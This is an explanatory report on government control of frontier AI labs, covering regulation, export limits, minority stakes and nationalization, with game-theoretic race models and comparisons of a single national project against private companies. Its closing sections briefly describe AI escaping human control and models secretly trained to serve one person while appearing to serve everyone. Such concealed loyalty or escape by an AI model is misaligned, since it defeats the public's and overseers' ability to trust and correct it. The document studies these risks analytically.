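# Government Control of Advanced AI Development: Regulation, Restriction and Nationalization

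## The forms that government control of AI can take

Government control of AI development is a state's power to decide how companies build the most capable AI systems, who may have those systems and what people may do with them. It ranges from asking a company to report a large project to buying the company and appointing its managers. These systems, called frontier AI, are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a small number of firms build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are in the private sector, and so far the US government has dealt with them mostly through rules, contracts and requests. People disagree about whether that will last, partly because the models now matter for cyberattacks, intelligence and military planning, and partly because people use "nationalization" to mean too many different things to argue about it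 clearly.

### How the question arose

In *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would push governments into an arms race, in which they would back national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. He listed nine things a state could do, from the most common, paying for research, to the least common, nationalizing key AI companies. He expected governments to use the less common measures much more within a few years. His test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale, or should even now buy the company back. The Conservative members of Parliament he spoke to always responded by citing British Leyland, a car maker that the state had rescued in the 1970s with poor results. In Hogarth's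 essay, the state more often supports its AI companies than controls them. At least one of his predictions was wrong. He thought the US government would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action because it needed them against China, but it later sued both.

For years the idea of a government takeover of AI circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and scenario writers, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). It reached the wider public in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's models. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports how two executives reacted that March. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and spurned the military would end up nationalized. Sam Altman,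 the head of OpenAI, said it might be better if artificial general intelligence were a government project, though this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, but it had relented by July 1, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer observed that every technological revolution brings calls for political control and urged the country to reject such calls for AI. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the ground that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

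### What there is to control

Building a frontier model takes people, data, algorithms and compute (specialized chips and the data centers that house them). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the work in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using further examples and rewards for good answers, and afterward build it into a product such as a chatbot. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of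 numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

Compute is the input to AI development that a state can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it takes up so much space and electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Officials can measure and verify computing power. And very few firms can design and make the best chips, so governments have few companies to monitor. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict, since copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

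Skilled researchers are also scarce. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading-edge research. A state can limit their travel or require them to get security clearances, but it cannot easily make them do their best work. The Cairo Review warns that even a Chinese laboratory could fall behind if nationalization drove away its best researchers. A company can guard model weights while they are only on its own servers, but nobody can recall them once a thief, or the company itself, has put them on the internet.

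Controlling access to compute has also become a somewhat less effective way to control AI development. Some developers use distillation, in which they cheaply train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Others spread a training run over several data centers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that both methods let groups with less money get further in AI development than they once could.

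A government can intervene at three points: development, release and use. Development covers building the model and using it inside the company. Release is the decision to give outsiders access, either through the company's servers, which the company can later cut off, or as downloadable weights, which it cannot take back. Use is what customers then do with the model. Governments regulate most products at release and use, but for AI this leaves a gap, because a laboratory can run a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Sastry and colleagues argue that some dangers may be worse in that period, because a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and its own weights. They conclude that rules are needed for development as well as deployment.

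### A ladder of control

The eight forms of control below are listed roughly from least to most intrusive. Some examples come from other industries because the US government has not applied every form to an AI laboratory.

1. Reporting duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 obliged companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, to report large computing clusters and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

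2. Testing. An executive order of June 2026 offers laboratories a 30-day procedure for giving the federal government access to a model before release, so that officials can run classified tests on it. Taking part is voluntary.

3. Licensing. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The order of June 2026 rejects a rule of this kind for frontier models.

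4. Export limits. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its two newest models, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The ban took in foreigners inside the United States, Anthropic's own employees among them, and The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

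5. Priority contracts. Under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, the government can put its own orders at the front of a company's queue. It did so in April 2020 with an order for 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. It might one day do so with chips or data center capacity.

6. Minority stakes. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

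7. Management from within. In September 2008 a federal regulator took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. Private shareholders kept their shares.

8. Ownership. Britain became the majority owner of British Leyland in 1975.

A stronger form of intervention does not always give the government more control over a company. Owning a tenth of Intel does not by itself let the government stop a product launch, whereas one letter about exports led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The distinction between binding and voluntary measures is also less clear in practice than on paper. The 30-day testing procedure is voluntary, but The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects them to provide early access. A firm that hopes for federal contracts, power connections and chip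 export permits may not feel free to decline.

### Ownership, custody and release authority

People tend to use "nationalization" for three different powers. Ownership is title to the company and a claim on its profits. Custody is physical possession of the weights. Release authority is the right to decide whether and when to release a model, and to whom. A state can have one of these powers without the others, as the example of an imaginary company, Larkfield, illustrates.

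Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a frontier model. Investors own the company, the weights are stored on rented servers, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model. Congress then bans the release of models as large as Larkfield's without a federal permit. The government now has authority over the model's release, though it owns no shares in Larkfield and has never held a copy of the weights.

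Suppose instead that there is no permit law, but Larkfield is worried about foreign spies and agrees to keep its only copy of the weights in a guarded federal data center. The state then has custody of the weights, but by contract Larkfield still chooses its customers and keeps the revenue. That arrangement might not survive a serious quarrel, since the government runs the building and can turn off the machines.

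If a federal fund bought 60 percent of Larkfield in non-voting shares, the state would own most of the company and collect most of the dividends, but it might still not learn about the next model until the press reported it.

Real cases are more complicated because they often involve a fourth party. Many laboratories rent their computers from cloud companies such as Amazon, which therefore physically hold the weights and see much of what happens on those computers. The Cairo Review suggests that these firms may become somewhat like regulators themselves. It mainly concludes that the fight in the United States is now over the authority to release models, with ownership a secondary issue, and the events of June 2026 fit that reading.

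### Hard and soft nationalization

In hard nationalization, the top two rungs of the ladder, the state takes ownership or direct management of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the company stays privately owned, but the state gains decisive influence over it through contracts, rules, security requirements or a minority stake.

The best-known forecast of hard nationalization came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who predicted in 2024 that the US government would gather frontier research into one national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, replied that control would more likely arrive piece by piece. The group agrees with Aschenbrenner that private American laboratories lead the field, that their models will affect the balance of military power, and that the US government puts a very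 high value on staying ahead of its rivals, so it will want a say in what the laboratories do.

Convergence Analysis expects policymakers to fear that a government takeover would destroy the American lead in AI, which they credit to competition between private firms. A takeover would also be extremely hard to carry out. Unlike the atomic research of the 1940s, the AI industry had drawn more than a trillion dollars of private money by 2024, and several of the leading laboratories were closely tied to companies worth over a trillion each. Above all, the group thinks a takeover would be unnecessary. It lists thirteen families of policy levers, from on-site inspectors to control over who may buy computing power, and argues that some mixture of them would meet nearly any security need at lower cost. The group still considers total nationalization possible as a last resort. In one of its scenarios,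 set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology startup outright after discovering that the firm's AI can design bioweapons.

Of these reasons, the argument from cost has become stronger over the past two years, as investors valued Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion by mid-2026. The argument from free-market conviction looks weaker. A Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* shows that a Republican administration has acquired shares in dozens of companies without asking Congress, which few people would have predicted in 2024. Still, buying minority stakes gives the government far less control than running a laboratory would.

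The disagreement also depends on whether the listed obstacles would hold in an emergency, which neither side can settle yet. They are the obstacles of a normal industry in normal times. If a president came to believe that one company was about to build something that would decide the country's fate, lawyers and accountants would probably find a way around them. Convergence Analysis offers a partial answer, that officials will take years to become that alarmed and in the meantime will try milder measures, which may work. That seems plausible if progress is gradual, but much less so if it comes suddenly.

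*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) counts subsidies, government purchasing and export controls as the beginnings of nationalization, and concludes that it "has already begun". That standard is too broad, since by it most governments have also begun to nationalize farming. Regular inspections don't make slaughterhouses and banks state enterprises, and a forecast of soft nationalization is of little use if any new rule would confirm it. The word "decisive" in the definition should therefore exclude weaker measures such as voluntary testing. An order that takes a company's best model off the market comes close to being decisive while it is in force.

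### Takeover and capture

Companies can also gain control of the rules or agencies meant to govern them, which is known as regulatory capture. From outside, this can look much like state control, because both may start from the same statute. A license for large training runs, for example, gives the state real power over the laboratories if the agency employs its own engineers and sometimes refuses applications, but it mainly keeps out newcomers if only the three richest firms can afford to comply and their former staff write the tests. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to prepare for the automation of AI research, but one of their five conditions for any measure is that it should not create mechanisms that are likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

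The two are hardest to tell apart when the public holds shares. Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the public a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Kalash, who favors limited stakes, says the companies would get political cover in return, among other things. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a referee, and that a referee with a personal stake in the teams brings "a whole host of problems". If the treasury owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever a regulator held back an OpenAI model, which could make the government less willing to use the powers it already had.

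## Theory: what governments stand to gain and lose by taking control

Whether a government wants to control AI development is a separate question from whether it has the power to do so. Theories of government control are mostly about the first question, and cover what officials would gain from control, what they would give up, and how a rival state would respond. Most of this work is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, and the rivals are usually the United States and China. Nobody has built such a system, so the arguments depend heavily on their premises.

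### Why a state might not leave superintelligence to start-ups

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a national project comes from *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will transform military power within years, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. A private company cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service.
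3. A democracy will not let a chief executive command what amounts to its most powerful weapon.
4. Once AI systems do most AI research, life-and-death decisions will come every week and on poor evidence, too fast for ordinary regulation.
5. Officials will realize all this in time to act.

He concludes that the United States will have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a forecast, though he also thinks the project is the only sane option. He expects a looser arrangement than the Manhattan Project; the military might employ the researchers, but he thinks a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government is more likely. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and the Pentagon would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing.

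The military case for government control relies heavily on an analogy with the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies do not resemble the bomb, and asks which hard step in AI development the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software that turns a model into a working agent would be difficult to keep from China, since a few engineers at a start-up can build a good version in months. Chips are a better candidate, but a government can restrict them without running an AI laboratory.

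Aschenbrenner considers the security premise almost enough by itself to justify a government takeover. But it gives the state a reason only to guard the weights, vet the staff and protect the buildings, not to choose the research program or the customers, so it supports government custody of the weights better than a takeover. The premise about command is harder to address with measures short of a takeover. Even officials who care nothing for AI safety would object to a company that could overpower them, and Aschenbrenner thinks a laboratory with superintelligence could do so.

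The weakest premise is that officials will act in time. Aschenbrenner's analogy is the spring of 2020, when American leaders dismissed Covid for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions. But the government responded to that emergency with spending, rules and bulk purchases, and the vaccine makers stayed private. His other example is the atomic project, which began with a letter from Einstein in 1939 and a $6,000 grant to Enrico Fermi. It became a full-scale effort only in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. Officials might not get so clear a signal about superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. By October 2026 the laboratories had not merged, though the period Aschenbrenner predicted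 for this has not ended. He also has a financial interest in the subject because he invests in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out.

### What a race does to safety

If Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes, a government has to consider how a race would affect the technology it wants to control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

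A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up. The leader would like to take full precautions, but if it sets its safety level above 0.4, the runner-up gains by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. So the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

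The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

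Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's can vary, and knowing everyone's may be safer if enmity is low and skill counts for little.

The model has mixed implications for a government considering a takeover. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams, and a national project would merge the American ones. But it might also replace competition between companies with hostility between states. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 45 percent with five teams at an enmity of 0.5 and 42 percent with two teams at an enmity of 1, so the higher enmity cancels nearly all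 the benefit of having fewer teams.

### When holding back serves a state's own interest

In the Armstrong model every team races, and the only choice is how carefully. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford ask whether a state should race at all. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions but argue that they make the race self-defeating.

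An AI system gives a government a decisive advantage only if it undoes nuclear deterrence and arrives suddenly. If progress were gradual, rivals would catch up or intervene before the leader got far enough ahead. But a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack first. A sudden leap also leaves engineers little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be especially dangerous. Even if the engineers succeed, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

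Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the data centers and electricity involved. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

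Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above one half.

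The argument does not favor unilateral restraint either. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cares only about its own survival builds the system.

How bad losing control would have to be before restraint pays is the subject of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model a leading state and a trailing state each choose to race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or to pause. The main variable is the cost of catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty. The formulas then give two thresholds:

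- Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, both thresholds fall, because racing gives less of an advantage. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, it also becomes possible that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

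Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is one of several possible situations, and which one applies depends on how much governments fear losing control. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have not settled the matter either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) accounts for the profits states earn along the way and their beliefs about how soon the technology will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation can become possible once the players count risks that accumulate over time.

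A state that wants to pause AI development needs as much power over its laboratories as one that wants to race, because its promise to stop means little if companies can ignore it. Under the race models, governments therefore have a reason to take control of development whether they intend to race or pause.

### Whether rivals would sabotage a state project

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, claim that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals so badly that they would sabotage its work, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centers. If every state expects this, the paper argues, the threat of sabotage deters them all from trying for a monopoly. On this view, a government that started a crash program to finish before its rivals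 could interfere would provoke them to interfere.

The threat works only if rivals can see how far a project has come and can stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but worry that this could change. The theory also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign states. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, whose first purpose is to shut out foreign intelligence. Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting dilemma: if spies can get in, rivals keep pace by stealing the research, and if they cannot, rivals have more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also mean putting the work in fewer places, which would make a single strike more effective.

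Rendall and colleagues doubt that the attack would happen. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

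Researchers also disagree about whether superintelligence would threaten nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack a national project, and the United States has less reason to start one.

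Sabotage seems to me the weakest basis for predicting what governments will do, because leaders would have to fear superintelligence enough to risk a war, yet stay calm enough to limit their attack to a data center.

 

### What a takeover could destroy

Even if no rival interferes, a government may damage a laboratory by seizing it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the most detailed version of this objection. Its author, jhallard, spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory and wrote the piece after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The Defense Production Act developed around steel and ships, industries in which a plant can keep making the same product under new control. A frontier laboratory has no fixed recipe, and much of what its staff know is tacit. They use this knowledge every day but could not write it down, for example when they judge which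 experimental results to trust or why a training run has gone wrong.

The people who have this knowledge can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to care more about the mission than about earning more.

jhallard imagines a government putting increasing pressure on one laboratory. It first demands an existing model, which falls behind the competition within a quarter. It then demands the newest model, but the company's training makes that model refuse some military tasks, so the government forces the company to train the refusals out. The work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors worry that the government will requisition what they have paid for, and the company struggles to raise the money it has promised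 to spend on computers. The government guarantees the company's debts in exchange for board seats and more oversight. These slow the company down further, and the state ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

This thought experiment assumes that staff and customers can leave for rival laboratories. If a government took over all the leading American laboratories at once, they would have fewer places to go, though researchers could still retire, move abroad or work less hard. The objection also weakens as AI does more of the research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most laboratory employees by the time superintelligence arrives, in which case their knowledge would matter much less. A takeover is therefore most likely to wreck a laboratory if it happens early, when officials have the least reason to attempt it.

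Governments also have a financial reason not to take over a laboratory. While it is private, its investors pay for the chips and bear the losses, and the state collects taxes from the company, its staff and its suppliers. After a takeover, the treasury would have to pay for the next data center, and Aschenbrenner expects the cost to reach trillions. The treasury would receive any profits, but it would lose tax revenue if the laboratory's customers went elsewhere. Investors in other AI companies, and perhaps in other strategic industries, would also demand a higher return to cover the risk that the government would take over their companies too.

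### A worked example

Government control is worthwhile when the reduction in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the damage the disaster would do, exceeds the value of the lost progress plus the cost of the control. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage and AI progress is worth 100. A takeover cuts the risk of disaster to 3 percent, loses 30 percent of the progress and costs 10. Light control, such as compulsory testing, cuts the risk by a fifth, loses 5 percent of the progress and costs 2. If officials believe the risk is 5 percent, a takeover prevents expected damage of 20, but the lost progress and costs total 40, for a net loss of 20. Light control prevents expected damage of 10, and the lost progress and costs total 7, for a net gain of 3.

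| Risk as officials see it | Takeover | Light control |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −40 | −1 |
| 5% | −20 | +3 |
| 10% | +30 | +13 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best below a perceived risk of 3.5 percent, light control such as testing is best from there to about 7.9 percent, and a takeover is best above that. A government could therefore move from light control to a takeover after a modest rise in the risk it perceives, even if the technology has not changed.

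The ranking is just as sensitive to the other numbers. If jhallard is right that laboratories are fragile, and a takeover loses half the progress instead of 30 percent, its net gain at a perceived risk of 10 percent drops to 10, and light control is better. A government can also try to reduce the damage instead of the risk. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of advanced AI, however fast it comes, by making its systems more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. If such measures halved the damage to 500, a takeover at 10 percent risk would lose 5, while light control would still gain 3.

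Nobody knows how likely a takeover is, and neither this example nor the race models can show it. Roussel and colleagues derive their 15 percent from surveys of experts, which record opinions about something that has never happened. The models also leave out much of what governments do in practice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs allows only two states, a single decision and no middle course between racing and pausing. It also treats each country as one rational person, although an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before the next one.

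### When companies want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the assumption that a government acts for the country as a whole and treated regulation as something that politicians supply and interest groups demand. A rule that favors an industry may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each consumer a few dollars, so the companies have good reason to organize, lobby and donate, and consumers have little reason even to find out about the rule. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly serves them.

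His examples included American airlines, whose regulator had admitted no new major carrier since it was created in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers used many of them and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could not yet compete. The theory does not fit every case, however. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers.

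Stigler's theory suggests that established AI laboratories might welcome a licensing rule with fixed costs that start-ups could not afford. These laboratories might also prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, or hope that accepting mild rules now will spare them a takeover later.

But a company can also ask for regulation because it fears the race. In the Armstrong model, each team would be safer if all of them took more precautions, but a team that does so alone may lose. A binding rule solves that problem, so we can't infer a company's motive just from its request for regulation. The details of the request are better evidence. A company that wants to slow its rivals will favor rules that impose fixed costs and exempt existing models, while one that fears the race should accept limits on its own largest training runs.

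Capture can also follow a takeover, particularly in the Boeing-style partnership that Aschenbrenner expects. If only one merged laboratory could build the most advanced models, and only its staff understood how, the government would have no other supplier. It would also depend on that staff to tell it whether the work was safe.

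## Would a single government project be safer?

People who favor merging the American laboratories under the government expect that a single project would have no domestic rival to race, could guard its model weights better, and could stop when the work became dangerous. Researchers who have examined these claims mostly write about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. They compare three arrangements: private companies under regulation, one national project, and one project that the United States runs in partnership with its allies and companies. Nobody has tried either kind of government project with AI, so the comparisons rest on reasoning and analogies with other technologies.

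*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It ranks the arrangements on seven properties, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Property | Private companies | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
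| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In Belfield's judgment, a national project ranks first only on security, and last on racing, conflict and misuse. The table gives only ranks, so it doesn't show how much safer a national project would be than a company. It also doesn't show whether a high risk of war should outweigh everything else.

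### Racing at home and abroad

Merging American companies into one project would remove the pressure on each to release its model before the others do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies look for flaws in their rivals' models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

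A simpler argument for merging is that every extra project is another chance to build a system that nobody can control. If three companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 14 percent. A single project with the same 5 percent risk would be much safer. But if that project hurried and its risk rose to 15 percent, the risk would be slightly higher than with three companies.

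Whether a single project would hurry depends largely on China. Pooling the companies' chips could speed up American work and lengthen the country's lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. But Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify, though it concedes that China may not have enough chips to speed up much.

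### Guarding the weights

Researchers at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, and only the top two can keep out a determined state. According to Belfield, no company had reached the third level as of 2024. The higher levels would require companies to investigate employees' finances and private lives, approve their foreign travel in advance, and have them work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, because it would slow research and drive people away. Some of it might be illegal without a government order, since American employers generally may not turn away non-citizens without one.

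A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to enter. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to stop terrorists and small states from stealing the model weights than to stop China, which is among the strongest attackers and would have more reason to try.

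The security case for merging also assumes that the government can protect only one laboratory. It could guard several, or require each company to meet a high security standard. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail, but its researchers say they are not security experts. If they are wrong, security would be one of the best reasons for a single project.

### Room to slow down

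In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a single project could set one standard for when to stop, without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it.

However, the government would probably have created the project to beat China, and that makes stopping politically difficult even with a comfortable lead. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, consider this close to fatal. It takes time to notice that an AI system has dangerous goals and more time to correct them, so a project in a hurry will solve only the easiest problems. They rate a US national project as follows, alongside the lightly regulated private development that they saw in 2025:

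| Risk | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by terrorists and others | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project reduces the danger from terrorists but increases the danger from governments, and the risk of losing control stays high.

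Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise:

1. China overtakes it.
2. Terrorists or rogue states obtain dangerous capabilities.
3. A rival threatens or starts a war.
4. The project runs short of chips, or its methods stop improving.
5. Its AI escapes human control.
6. Its AI does not produce a decisive military advantage.
7. Its government abuses the AI, or is too afraid of abuse to use it.

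Any one of these would stop the project from reaching its goal. Even if each had only a 10 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, the project would have less than a 50 percent chance of success.

They do see one advantage in centralization. If the government decided that the work was too dangerous, it would have fewer developers to stop, and the project's staff could switch to building the monitoring technology that an international halt would need. But stopping would require the people in charge to give up the power they had just acquired.

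### Accountability and secrecy

The basic democratic argument for public control is that voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. That argument is weaker if voters don't know what the project is doing, as was the case with the Manhattan Project. According to Belfield, the government paid for part of it through an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and there was no public debate about whether to build or use the bomb.

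Secrecy can also cause a government to misjudge its rivals. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and Belfield thinks secrecy contributed to both panics because so few people could check the claims. The leaders of an AI project could likewise overestimate China's progress and then cut their own precautions. Belfield suggests protecting whistleblowers, encouraging internal debate, and giving Congress and the courts strong oversight powers. Each of these measures means sharing the project's information with more people, which makes leaks more likely.

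### Power in a few hands

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate too much power. When several companies have similar models, each has the expertise to recognize another's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. Each must also sell good models to keep its customers, so the rest of society gets access to them. A project without competitors could keep its best models to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because the president would have less time for each company.

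In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If the government then used that model throughout the army and the civil service, that person could control both. Outside experts might discover the loyalty, but with a single project, fewer of them would have the skill and access to do so.

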